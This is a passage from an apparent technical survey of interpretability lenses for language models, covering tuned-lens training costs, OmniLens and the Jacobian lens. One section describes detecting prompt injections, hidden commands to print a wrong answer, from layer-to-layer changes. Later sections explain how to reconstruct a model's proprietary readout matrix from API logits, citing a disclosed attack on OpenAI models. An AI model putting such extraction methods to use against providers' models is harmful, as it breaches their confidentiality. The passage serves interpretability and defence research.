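The 2023 tests covered models of up to 20 billion parameters and used 16.4 million tokens of text for each. The researchers measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain predictions are about the real next token. A perplexity of 20 is as bad as guessing evenly among 20 tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family tested, including GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT, where the logit lens had done poorly. The tuned lens also had much less bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B.

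These improvements are partly built in, because the translator is trained to match the model's output and both measures score that match. A lens could do well on them by using patterns in the hidden state that the model itself does not use. Belrose and colleagues tested for this in Pythia 410M. They searched for the directions in the layer-18 hidden state that most affected the lens, erased each one by setting it to its average value, and ran the rest of the model. The effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little on the model.

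Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to Pythia 6.9B, using translators that the original researchers had published. When the model answers a multiple-choice question, the lens shows the permitted answers reaching the top ranks at roughly the middle layers, after which the model chooses among them. To check this without a lens, the team copied hidden states from a sentiment task into the model while it answered multiple-choice questions. The model still answered with a letter when they copied at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied at a later one. The change happened at about the depth the lens had indicated.

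The readings from the earliest layers are harder to interpret. The logit lens mostly showed uncommon tokens there, while the tuned lens mostly shows common ones. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the tuned lens's top token was one of the ten most common more than 75 percent of the time, compared with about a third for the model's final predictions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model begins with a statistical guess and refines it. But if a hidden state contained nothing the translator could use, the translator would also favor common tokens, because predicting the average distribution would then reduce the divergence most, and its bias term alone could produce that distribution. The team ran further checks on the lens and believes the readings reflect information in the early layers. I would still treat a common token at layer 1 as weak evidence about what the model is doing.

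A translator can also predict the final answer too well. Because training compares it only with the model's output, it may turn a hidden state that represents an intermediate step directly into the final answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this among the method's main limitations and cites evidence that the tuned lens skips such steps more than the logit lens does. On the earlier question about the color of Mars, a researcher might see only "red".

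The translators don't always help with other kinds of input either. *LatentLens* (2026) tested them on visual tokens, the vectors that represent parts of an image inside a language model. The tuned lens beat the logit lens in only one of four combinations of language model and image encoder, by 1.8 percentage points. In one of the others, it made the early layers easier to interpret but did 31 to 44 points worse at layers 24 to 31.

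### Detecting attacks with and without a lens

Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input. They gave Pythia 12B nine sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without an added command to print a wrong answer. They tried two detectors, both fitted only to normal prompts, that looked for unusual changes in the answers' probabilities from layer to layer. They scored each detector by how often it rated an attacked prompt as more unusual than a normal one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One detector scored 1.00 on five of the nine sets with the tuned lens, but between 0.61 and 1.00 on the same five with the logit lens.

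However, a method that used no lens did just as well on those five. It measured how far a middle layer's hidden state was from those of normal prompts. This requires neither W_U nor translators, so an activation-only interface would have been enough for this task.

The tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens may also depend on the model. When Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, the logit lens averaged at least 0.995 on the same five sets. But on harder sets of science questions, trained translators raised the 70B model's score from 0.68 to 0.80 on one set and from 0.56 to 0.67 on another.

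### The data bill for a 70B model

An outsider who trains translators through an interface has to receive the hidden states for all the training text. The 2023 recipe uses 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or 65.5 million tokens. For Llama 3.3 70B, each token has 80 hidden states of 8,192 numbers, or 1.31 megabytes at two bytes per number. The hidden states for all the tokens total about 86 terabytes, which would take eight days to transfer at one gigabit per second.

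| Item, for Llama 3.3 70B at 16 bits | Size |
|---|---|
| Hidden states at all 80 layers, 65.5 million tokens | 86 TB |
| Final hidden states alone (included above) | 1.1 TB |
| Full logits for the same tokens | 17 TB |
| 80 finished translators | 10.7 GB |
| Readout | 2.1 GB |

The full logits would add about 17 terabytes, but anyone with the readout can compute them from the final hidden states. Without the readout, a researcher would need the logits or probabilities as a training target and still couldn't compute the lens's own predictions. The readout is about 40,000 times smaller than the hidden states, so a provider willing to send the hidden states could include it with almost no extra traffic.

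The 80 translators have about 5.4 billion parameters in total. If the provider trained them itself, it could keep the hidden states on its own machines and send out only the 10.7 gigabytes of finished translators.

A researcher could also request fewer layers. Training one translator requires the hidden states of only its own layer and the last layer, about 2.1 terabytes. Requesting every fourth layer would take about 21 terabytes, and the resulting translators could also be used on the layers in between if the penalty for doing so is as small in this model as in Pythia 12B. The program can delete each batch after using it, which reduces the storage needed at any one time to about 340 gigabytes but doesn't reduce the amount of data transferred.

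One can also train a new unembedding matrix for each layer instead of a translator. This could suit someone without W_U, since the new matrices would replace it and training would require only hidden states and the model's output probabilities. But 80 such matrices would hold 84 billion numbers, more than the model itself. Belrose and colleagues found that this approach needed considerably more training steps and larger batches, and often ended with worse perplexity.

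*L³* (2026), a paper on adding large lookup tables to transformers, trained a new normalization and unembedding matrix for each layer. The training went through only 4.2 million tokens of text, but did so 500 times, for a total of about 2.1 billion tokens, 32 times as many as in the 2023 recipe. It also started from the model's original readout, which an outsider might not have. The repeated passes are still of interest because a researcher who keeps the hidden states has to download them only once. For a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B, the hidden states for 4.2 million tokens would take up 5.5 terabytes. Translators trained on so little text might fit it better than they fit other text.

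### OmniLens and smaller translators

Pettyjohn and colleagues built OmniLens to make training affordable for large models. It can read the hidden states as well as the inputs and outputs of attention and of the feedforward networks. They trained 482 lenses for Llama 3.3 70B, six for each of its 80 layers and two more at the ends of the model.

The first saving comes from the translator's matrix. OmniLens writes it as

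A_ℓ = I + BC

where I is the identity, B has 8,192 rows and 64 columns, and C has 64 rows and 8,192 columns. Such a translator has rank 64, meaning that its matrix can change the hidden state only along 64 directions. Each one holds about 1.06 million numbers instead of 67 million, a reduction of 98.4 percent. All 482 together hold 509 million, less than a tenth of what 80 full translators would.

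The researchers measured the loss of accuracy on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. Averaged over the layers, the divergence from the model's output rose from 0.543 to 0.600 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). At the last layer it rose only from 0.041 to 0.043, less than the variation between repeated runs of the full version. The two versions of the lens agreed on the top word 89 percent of the time at the last layer, 70 percent on average and 57 percent at the first layer, so the loss is greatest in the early layers, where the logit lens most needs correcting.

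Researchers disagree about why small translators work. Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni (2026), in *Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability*, tested a similar method on models of up to 32 billion parameters and argue that full translators already have a low-rank structure. Pettyjohn and colleagues found otherwise in GPT-2 Small. Cutting a trained full translator to rank 64 raised the divergence at the last layer by 54 percent, but a translator trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7 percent of the full one. They argue that training finds a different solution, which only has to work on vectors the model produces. Training small translators directly therefore seems safer than compressing large ones.

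### Computing the loss on fewer tokens

The second saving is in the readout, which accounts for most of the computation. Applying W_U at all 80 layers takes more computation than running the model, and backpropagating through it takes about as much again. Each lens also produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, which takes a lot of memory.

OmniLens offers two ways to use fewer logits. The simpler one compares the lens and the model only on the model's most likely tokens, such as the top 256. The other calculates the contribution of the most likely tokens exactly and estimates that of the rest from a random sample, weighted so that the estimate is correct on average. It still computes every logit briefly, because it needs the total that softmax divides by.

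| Rank-64 lenses on GPT-2 Small | Peak memory | Divergence, last layer | Divergence, average | Divergence, first four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 16.3 GB | 0.043 | 0.600 | 1.019 |
| Top 256 tokens | 4.7 GB | 0.054 | 1.053 | 1.893 |
| Top 256 plus 256 sampled | 8.2 GB | 0.067 | 0.637 | 1.062 |

Using only the top 256 tokens saves the most memory, but it nearly doubles the divergence in the first four layers. This suggests that a lens trained from an interface that returns log-probabilities for only 20 tokens would do poorly. Sampling the rest of the vocabulary avoids most of the increase in the early layers but makes the last layer somewhat worse.

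For the 70B model, using smaller translators saved much more memory than computing the loss on a sample of the vocabulary. During training, each translator parameter takes up 12 bytes, because the optimizer stores several values for it. The 482 full-rank translators would need 388 gigabytes, and OmniLens would have to fit them on one GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. The rank-64 versions need 6.1 gigabytes. With these smaller translators, training peaked at 35.5 gigabytes per GPU with the whole vocabulary and 34.7 with the sample, so either would have fit.

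The run used 96 A100 GPUs in 24 machines and took roughly 15 hours, or about 360 machine-hours. It processed 393,216 tokens per step for 250 steps, 98 million in total. The average divergence had leveled off by about step 100, although the last layer was still improving at the end.

Nobody has measured how much accuracy the small translators lose at this size, because the team could not train full ones for comparison. On Llama 3 8B, the largest model for which they had both, the two kinds detected the easier prompt injections equally well but differed on finer questions, such as the layer after which the lens's top word stops changing. The small translators came within one layer of the full ones on only 31 to 38 percent of examples, and the full ones' top word settled four to five layers earlier on average. Pettyjohn and colleagues count this in favor of the full version, though settling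 earlier could also mean that it skips intermediate steps.

They also trained 126 lenses on Llama 3.1 405B for eight steps, using the same 96 GPUs. The loss fell from 57.6 to 40.2 over about 197,000 tokens, 0.3 percent of the number in the 2023 recipe. They present the run only as proof that the software works at that scale.

### Which savings reduce traffic

Most of these savings help whoever runs the training but do little for a researcher who has to download the hidden states. A rank-64 translator takes in the same 8,192 numbers per token as a full one. The finished lenses are smaller to distribute, since a set of 80 would take up about 170 megabytes instead of 10.7 gigabytes.

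| Change | Memory for training | Hidden states to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-64 translators | Much lower | Same |
| Loss on fewer tokens | Lower | Same |
| Model weights stored at 8 bits | Lower for whoever runs the model | Same |
| Fewer layers | Lower | Lower |
| Fewer training steps | Same | Lower |
| Several passes over saved hidden states | Same | Lower |
| 482 lenses instead of 80 | Higher | About six times higher |

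Computing the loss on fewer vocabulary tokens could reduce traffic slightly if the interface sent output probabilities instead of final hidden states. The top 512 tokens and their probabilities would take about 3 kilobytes per position, compared with 257 kilobytes for all the logits, but the hidden states from the 80 layers would still take 1,310 kilobytes.

Stopping early would help more. At OmniLens's batch size, 100 steps would require about 52 terabytes for the 80 hidden states, and 250 steps about 129. Reading all 482 locations for the full run would require about 776 terabytes, although an interface could omit some vectors that the user can calculate by adding others together.

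The extra locations may be worth having. In an experiment on Llama 3 8B, Pettyjohn and colleagues used the lens to find the parts of the model where toxic words were most visible, then changed those parts to make the model's text less toxic. Toxic words were least visible in the outputs of the feedforward networks, but changing those outputs reduced the toxicity of the text the most. A researcher with only the 80 hidden states could not have made that comparison directly.

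### Reusing translators after fine-tuning

Providers update their models often, and training new translators for every version would require data each time. Belrose and colleagues tested whether old translators still work after fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. They trained one lens on Meta's LLaMA 13B and another on Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other developers had fine-tuned from it. They then used LLaMA's translators on Vicuna, with Vicuna's own unembedding matrix.

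On a collection of conversations, the borrowed translators did about as well as the ones trained for Vicuna. On RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data, they increased the divergence from the model's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte of text. English text has roughly four bytes per token, so this is a nontrivial increase of about 1.2 bits per token at the worst layer. The borrowed translators still did substantially better than the logit lens.

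Trimigno and colleagues also report that their small translators transfer well to models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Both results concern transfer from a model to a fine-tuned version of it. Two models trained separately may represent the same information in entirely different directions, as the rotation argument shows, so a translator for one would generally be useless for the other. Developers also now train their models with much more reinforcement learning than Vicuna's makers used, which could change the hidden states more.

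If a closed model is built on an open one, an outsider might be able to train translators on the open model and avoid the 86-terabyte transfer. However, the Vicuna test used the fine-tuned model's own W_U, so it does not show how well the lens would work with the open model's W_U.

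## Working out the missing readout from what an interface returns

A researcher who has a model's hidden states but not its readout matrix can sometimes reconstruct the matrix from the interface's other outputs, then use it to decode the hidden states into words. Logits, log-probabilities and even ordinary output text all carry information about the readout. How much a provider protects by withholding it therefore depends on what else the interface returns.

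### Final hidden states with full logits

Suppose an interface returns the hidden state after the last layer and the logits for the whole vocabulary. In a model with RMSNorm and no capping, write n for the hidden state divided by its root mean square, g for the learned scale and u(t) for a token's row in W_U. Then

logit(t) = (g ⊙ n) · u(t) = n · m(t), where m(t) = g ⊙ u(t)

The researcher can compute n, because the division needs no learned parameter, only the tiny constant under the square root. The interface returns the logit, so the only unknown is m(t), a list of d numbers for each token.

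Every token position gives one linear equation in those d numbers. With d positions there are d equations, and they have exactly one solution if the vectors n are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The same positions serve all tokens at once, since each position comes with a logit for every token. If N holds the normalized states as columns, L holds the logits as columns and M has the rows m(t), then

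L = MN, so M = LN⁻¹

Recovering the row (a, b) for "cat" in the toy model with scale (2, 0.5) takes two positions. The state (3, 4) normalizes to (0.85, 1.13) and gives "cat" a logit of 1.70, so 0.85a + 1.13b = 1.70. The state (1, 0) normalizes to (1.41, 0) and gives "cat" a logit of 2.83, so 1.41a = 2.83. The second equation gives a = 2, and the first then gives b = 0. The result, (2, 0), is the correct row, which is (1, 0) multiplied entry by entry by the scale.

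The regression can recover only M, the product of W_U and the scale, and can't separate the two. That is enough for the logit lens, which always uses them together. The lens for layer 40 applies M to h₄₀/rms(h₄₀), and training a tuned lens requires the same product.

For Llama 3.3 70B, d is 8,192, so about 6,000 words of English would supply enough positions. The logits at those positions take up 2.1 gigabytes, the same as W_U, because the two tables have the same dimensions. A provider that returns all these logits has in effect sent the readout in another form. Solving the equations takes roughly nine trillion multiplications, a small job for one modern GPU.

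All of this is algebra, and it assumes exact numbers. Real interfaces round. A researcher would therefore collect several times d positions and use least squares, which finds the M that fits all of them best:

M = LNᵀ(NNᵀ)⁻¹

Extra positions average out the rounding errors, but they help little in directions that the final hidden states hardly use. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found that the final hidden states of GPT-2 Small effectively occupy only 757 of their 768 dimensions at 16-bit precision. At higher precision the other dimensions reappeared, with very small values. A regression would estimate M badly along those directions. The error would have little effect at the last layer, but a hidden state from layer 6 might have a large component along them, and the lens would then decode it incorrectly.

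### If the state has already gone through the final normalization

The vector is then z = g ⊙ n. Regressing the logits on z gives W_U but not the scale g, which the logit lens still needs for earlier layers.

The scale turns out to be recoverable too. RMSNorm gives every n the same length, so its squared entries add up to d (again ignoring the tiny constant). Since each entry of n is the matching entry of z divided by the scale,

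z₁²/g₁² + z₂²/g₂² + … + z_d²/g_d² = d

This is a linear equation in the d unknowns 1/gᵢ², so d suitable positions are enough to solve for them. In the toy model, the state (1, 0) becomes (2.83, 0) after normalization, which gives 8/g₁² = 2, so g₁ is 2 or −2. The state (3, 4) then gives 0.5 or −0.5 for g₂. These equations don't determine the signs, but learned scales are usually positive.

### Log-probabilities, LayerNorm and capped logits

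Log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary work as well as logits, because the two differ by the same constant for every token. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, remove the constant by centering (subtracting the average over the vocabulary). In the toy model, the state (3, 4) has logits of 1.70, 0.57 and 1.58 and log-probabilities of −0.80, −1.93 and −0.91. Centering turns both lists into 0.42, −0.72 and 0.30.

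Regression on centered values gives each row of M minus the average row. The missing average would add the same amount to every token's logit at any layer, so leaving it out changes neither the ranking nor the probabilities. If the interface divides all logits by a fixed temperature before softmax, the regression gives M divided by that temperature. The ranking stays the same, but the lens's probabilities match the temperature-adjusted output rather than the model's original output.

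With LayerNorm, the regression needs an intercept for each token to absorb the learned shift and any bias on the logits. But LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, which leaves the normalized states only d − 1 free dimensions, so the number of positions needed is still d. The regression can't determine what M would do to a vector whose entries are all equal, but after LayerNorm no hidden state from any layer has such a component.

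An outsider can tell from full logits which normalization a model uses. Carlini and colleagues subtracted the average logit vector and checked whether the outputs lost one dimension. The outputs lost a dimension for GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, but not for LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm.

Capping makes the regression less accurate. A researcher who knows the formula, such as Gemma 2's y = 30 · tanh(x/30), can recover the raw logit x from the capped logit y. But the curve is nearly flat close to the cap, so a small rounding error in y becomes a larger one in x. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a study of experiments that edit hidden states, reports that the answer tokens' raw logits in Gemma 2 had a median size of 1.4 times the cap, or 42, at the points it examined. For a logit of that size, the error in x is about 4.6 times the error in y.

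With capped log-probabilities, the researcher must also find one unknown constant per position before reversing the cap. This makes the problem nonlinear but adds very few unknowns. The documentation page *Gemma3 4B* lists no cap on the final logits, so not every model in the family has this complication.

### When only the top few tokens come back

If an interface returns only 20 log-probabilities per position, subtracting one of them from the other 19 cancels the shared normalizing constant and leaves 19 equations about differences between rows of the unembedding matrix. For Llama 3.3 70B, these differences contain about 1.05 billion unknowns, so solving for them would take about 55 million positions even if the equations covered the rows evenly.

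Coverage would be very uneven, because common words reach the top 20 constantly while many tokens almost never do. The researcher would get good rows for common words and poor or missing rows for the rest. The resulting lens could not show an unusual word even if the hidden state aligned with that word's true row.

Narrow questions need much less data. Comparing "trumpet" with "horn" at layer 40 requires only the difference between their two rows of M. Working out that difference takes 8,192 positions where both words appear among the top 20, which texts about jazz could plausibly supply.

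### Layer 0 in models with shared embeddings

If a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, each token's hidden state at layer 0, before any layer has added to it, is that token's row in W_U. A researcher can therefore recover the whole matrix without regression by requesting layer 0 for a text that contains every token in the vocabulary.

Gemma models multiply the embedding row by a fixed factor, the square root of the width, which the researcher can divide out. GPT-2 adds a position vector, but this vector is the same for every token at a given position. Adding one vector to all the rows of W_U shifts all logits equally, so it doesn't affect the lens.

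The rows still lack the learned scale. If the interface also returns final hidden states and the log-probabilities of the top 20 tokens at each position, the scale is easy to find because its d values are the only remaining unknowns. For a width of 8,192, 19 equations per position would make 432 positions enough in principle. Without shared embeddings, recovering the readout from only the top 20 tokens would be nearly hopeless.

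Sharing the matrix is no longer the more common arrangement in large models, though Jurafsky and Martin describe it that way. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemma as sharing the matrix and Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 as keeping two. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models share the matrix, while those from 8B upward don't. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports the same split by size, with sharing still standard in many small and medium models such as Llama 3.2 and SmolLM2. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) lists GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.5 among newer large models with separate matrices.

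Gemma 4 is an exception. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists 1.41 billion embedding parameters for the 31B model and a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, which is consistent with a single matrix about 5,400 numbers wide. The training software documented by NVIDIA supports Gemma 4's mixture-of-experts model only with shared embeddings. Providers of closed models generally don't say whether their models share embeddings.

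An outsider could test whether the model uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its readout. If the rows from layer 0, once scaled, predict the model's actual output from its final hidden states, it does. The same check works for any reconstructed readout.

In a model with separate input and output matrices, layer 0 reveals little about the output matrix. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's input row with its output row in a version of OLMo-1B with separate matrices, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.012. Rotating one matrix to fit the other as well as possible raised it to 0.440, and the best linear map raised it to 0.574. A researcher would need the output matrix to find either map, and would still get only a rough copy of it.

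### Hidden states with sampled text

An interface might return hidden states and the text the model writes, but no scores at all. The researcher can then train a classifier that takes a normalized final hidden state and predicts the token the model chose. The classifier has the same form as the readout:

P(t) = exp(n · m(t)) / Σ exp(n · m(s))

If the model samples from its unaltered probabilities, then by standard statistical theory the best-fitting rows approach those of the true M as the data grows, except for a vector added to every row. If the software always picks the top token, the researcher sees only which token scored highest. Doubling every row would leave those top tokens unchanged, so the researcher could learn a ranking but not the probabilities.

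Rare tokens are the main difficulty. In a sample as large as the tuned lens's 65.5 million training tokens, a token that the model generates once in ten million would appear about seven times, giving the classifier few examples of it for estimating the 8,192 entries in its row. The classifier would learn mostly that the token is unlikely.

The prompts can supply more data. A text of 1,000 tokens contains 999 pairs of a hidden state and the token that came next. Developers fit W_U to pairs like these during pretraining, so for a model without later training, a classifier trained on them should come close to the real readout on common tokens. Later training shifts a chat model's predictions away from ordinary text, so samples of the model's own writing would be better training data.

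One classifier, for the last layer, is enough if the researcher can convert earlier hidden states into the last layer's form.

### Translators without the unembedding matrix

Hidden states alone are enough to learn how one layer's representation maps onto another's. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, tested this on the 48-layer GPT-2 and on BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. They ran 9,000 sentences from Wikipedia through each model and recorded the hidden states at one random position per sentence. For each pair of layers, they then used linear regression to find the matrix A that minimizes

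Σ ‖A h_ℓ − h_ℓ′‖²

where h_ℓ is the state at the earlier layer and h_ℓ′ the state at the later one. Neither the fitting nor the formula involves W_U.

The researchers tested the maps by using them to convert hidden states to the last layer's form, then applying the model's real readout. They compared the results with those of the logit lens, which skips the mapping. In GPT-2, the top word matched the model's own top word more often with mapping than without, by over 20 percentage points at every layer up to the 44th. In the early layers, the top word after mapping was among the model's ten most likely words 62 to 82 percent of the time.

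The difference was larger in BERT, where unmapped states from the first ten layers almost never gave a word to which the model assigned a high probability. The team also judged by hand whether the top five words fit the sentence grammatically, in 1,250 cases. A single plausible-looking list does not settle what a hidden state represents, but 85.4 percent of the words were plausible with the maps, compared with 52.8 percent without them.

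Without W_U, the maps can't produce words, but they still allow some measurements, such as how close the hidden state at layer 40 already is to the final one.

These maps need much less data than the tuned lens's training recipe. The GPT-2 experiment used between five and six sentences for each dimension of the hidden state. At the same ratio, Llama 3.3 70B would need about 46,000 positions, or 60 gigabytes for all 80 layers, compared with 86 terabytes for the tuned lens's recipe. These experiments don't show that the ratio holds for a model that large.

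Regression fits every entry of the final hidden state, including large entries that hardly affect the prediction, whereas the tuned lens's loss penalizes only errors that change the output probabilities. A researcher who later obtained the readout could start from the regression maps and train them further.

### Logits without hidden states

Providers have had to deal with the reverse case, where an interface returns logits but no hidden states. A logit vector for Llama 3.3 70B has 128,256 entries, but the model computes all of them from 8,192 numbers, so the vectors lie in a subspace of at most 8,192 dimensions. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, prove this for logits and for probabilities, and note that d independent outputs are enough to describe the whole subspace, where d is the width of the hidden state. They used this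 to estimate a width of about 4,096 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Carlini and colleagues went on to recover the matrix itself, as far as logits allow. They stack many logit vectors into one table and apply singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a table into its independent directions. The number of directions that clearly stand above the rounding noise gives the width, and the directions form a matrix

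W̃ = W_U G

where G is an unknown matrix with d rows and d columns. Any learned scale simply becomes part of G.

They first tested the method on six open models, whose real matrices they could check against. They found the G that best aligned each recovered matrix with the real one, then measured the remaining error. The root mean square error over all entries ranged from 0.00003 for Pythia 1.4B to 0.0006 for the largest GPT-2, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialized matrix. Storing LLaMA 7B's weights at 8 or 4 bits made no meaningful difference to finding its width.

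With OpenAI's permission, the team then tested five of the company's production models.

| OpenAI model | Width recovered | Error in W_U, after alignment | Cost of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Correct, but not published | Not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
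| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Correct, but not published | Not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths, and the researchers then deleted the data. The attack relied on OpenAI and Google offering both log-probabilities for the top tokens and an option to raise or lower chosen tokens' logits. After the disclosure, OpenAI stopped that option from affecting the log-probabilities it returns. Google also changed its interface to make the attack harder. According to Finlayson and colleagues' later paper, by 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still returned log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models.

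### Why the unknown map blocks a lens

Knowing how the tokens' logits depend on one another doesn't tell a researcher which hidden state produces which logits. In the toy model, the row for "the" is 0.7 times the row for "cat" plus 0.7 times the row for "dog", so the three logits always have the same relation. Someone who sees enough logits will discover this relation, but it holds whether the learned scale is (1, 1) or (2, 0.5), and those two scales give different top words for the same hidden state.

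In general, reading a normalized state n requires computing W̃G⁻¹n, but G is unknown. Carlini and colleagues prove that logits can never fully determine G, because a rotated model produces the same outputs. They mention a possible exception if a provider stores W_U with only a few bits per number. Perhaps only one choice of G would then give entries that fit the format, though finding it could be extremely hard.

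With final hidden states and logits for d positions, the regression at the start of this section gives M directly, without needing G. A matrix recovered earlier from logits would also help someone who now has only hidden states and sampled text. For a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B, they would need to fit the 67 million entries of G instead of the 1.05 billion entries of M. Since all tokens share G, fitting it on common tokens would also place the rare ones.

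Withholding only the final hidden state would not prevent this kind of reconstruction either. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that full log-probabilities determine the final hidden state up to an unknown linear map. A researcher could fit a regression from layer-40 states to this transformed final state, as Yom Din and colleagues fit their maps, and then apply W̃ to the output. The unknown map cancels because the regression's outputs are in the same coordinates that W̃ uses. This would give a trained lens similar to the tuned lens without requiring the real readout, but not a logit lens, which has to read the layer-40 state as it is. The method is derived from the two published results, and neither team tested it.

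### The ellipse in the outputs

The shape formed by the logits also gives information about G. RMSNorm gives all normalized states the same length, so they lie on a sphere, and multiplying by a matrix stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid (an ellipse in two dimensions). In the toy model with scale (1, 1), the logits of "cat" and "dog", plotted against each other, fall on a circle. With scale (2, 0.5), they fall on an ellipse four times as long as it is wide. The shape distinguishes the two scales, which the relation between the logits could not do.

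Fitting the ellipse determines M only up to a rotation, because rotating a sphere leaves it unchanged. Carlini and colleagues showed that the approach works on Pythia-14M, a very small model. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues tested a more robust version on a model with one million parameters and a width of 64. The estimated stretches, rotation and bias were close to the true ones, though the small constant in the normalization caused the stretches to be slightly but consistently underestimated.

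The difficulty grows quickly with width. An ellipse in 8,192 dimensions has about 33.6 million unknowns, so finding it takes as many outputs. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting them from a 70B model would cost over $16 million if it were priced like OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The fitting time grows with the sixth power of the width, so it is about 4.4 trillion times longer at 8,192 than at 64. Extrapolating from timed runs at widths of 8 to 256, they estimate thousands of years on 64 processor cores, but caution that this is only a rough guide. A faster algorithm may exist.

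Even a successful fit would not provide a lens, because the remaining rotation would scramble the words as thoroughly as before. With final hidden states, by contrast, ordinary regression finds the whole map, and the computation required grows only with the square of the width times the vocabulary size.

| The interface returns | What a researcher can infer | What stays unknown | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
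| Final hidden states and full logits | W_U times the learned scale, enough for both lenses | How to separate the two, which neither lens needs | Derivation |
| Final hidden states and full log-probabilities | The same, apart from a vector common to all rows | That vector, which has no effect | Derivation |
| Final hidden states and the top 20 log-probabilities | Rows for common tokens | Most rare tokens | Derivation |
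| Layer-0 states, in a model with shared embeddings | W_U | The learned scale, unless final states and some log-probabilities are available | Derivation |
| Final hidden states and sampled text | An approximate readout | Rare tokens, and probabilities if the model always picks its top token | Derivation |
| Earlier hidden states and full logits, without the final state | A trained lens for each layer | The logit lens | Derivation |
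| Hidden states only | Maps from one layer to another | All words | Experiments by Yom Din and colleagues on GPT-2 and BERT; proof for the unknown words |
| Full logits only | The width, and W_U up to an unknown linear map | The map, and so any lens | Experiments by Carlini and colleagues on open and commercial models |
| Full logits only, with an ellipse fit | W_U times the learned scale, up to a rotation | The rotation, and so any lens | Experiment by Finlayson and colleagues at width 64; impractical for large models |

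## The Jacobian lens and other ways to put hidden states into words

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, needs the same readout (the final normalization and unembedding matrix) as the logit lens. Fitting it also takes derivatives that hidden states don't provide. Some other methods turn hidden states into words or answers without the readout, but they need labeled examples, permission to write into the model, or a second language model trained to interpret the first.

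### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens measures how the later layers respond to a small change in the hidden state, whereas the logit lens ignores those layers and the tuned lens learns to imitate their output. Changing the hidden state at layer 40, for example, also changes the final hidden state, both at the same token position and at later ones. For a very small change, the effect is linear and is described by the Jacobian, a d-by-d matrix of derivatives.

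A Jacobian from a single prompt also reflects whatever that prompt happens to require. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic team therefore averaged over many texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers all the texts, every position t, and every position t′ at or after t. The lens multiplies a hidden state by this matrix and applies the model's own readout:

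JacobianLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = readout(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Fitting the matrices takes four steps.

1. The model reads a sequence of 128 tokens, and the program keeps the hidden states at every layer.
2. The program picks one entry of the final hidden state, adds it up over all positions, and runs a backward pass. This gives the derivative of that sum with respect to every earlier hidden state, at all layers at once.
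3. Averaging over positions turns the result into one row of each layer's matrix. The program repeats the backward pass for each of the d entries.
4. It averages the matrices over 1,000 sequences of text similar to pretraining data.

When all sequences have the same length, summing over the later positions instead of averaging them only multiplies the matrix by a constant, which the final normalization removes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team took derivatives of the second-to-last layer's state because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

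In the toy model, suppose the average covers two texts. Raising the first entry of the hidden state by 0.01 raises the final state's first entry by 0.01 in both. Raising the second entry by 0.01 raises the two final entries by 0.01 and 0.005 in one text and changes neither in the other. The averaged matrix has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.25), and it turns the state (3, 4) into (5, 1). With a scale of (1, 1), the logits are 1.39 for "cat", 1.16 for "the" and 0.28 for "dog", so "cat" ranks first, whereas the logit lens had put "the" first.

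Averaging keeps the effects that are consistent from text to text. If a small change to a hidden state raised the score of "cat" in one text and lowered it equally in another, the two effects would cancel and the lens would show no effect. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives a more precise account, in which the lens favors directions whose effects are large and similar across contexts and across different distances between positions. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the derivatives are concentrated in relatively few pairs of positions, and proposes building the lens from the strongest pairs and discarding the rest as noise.

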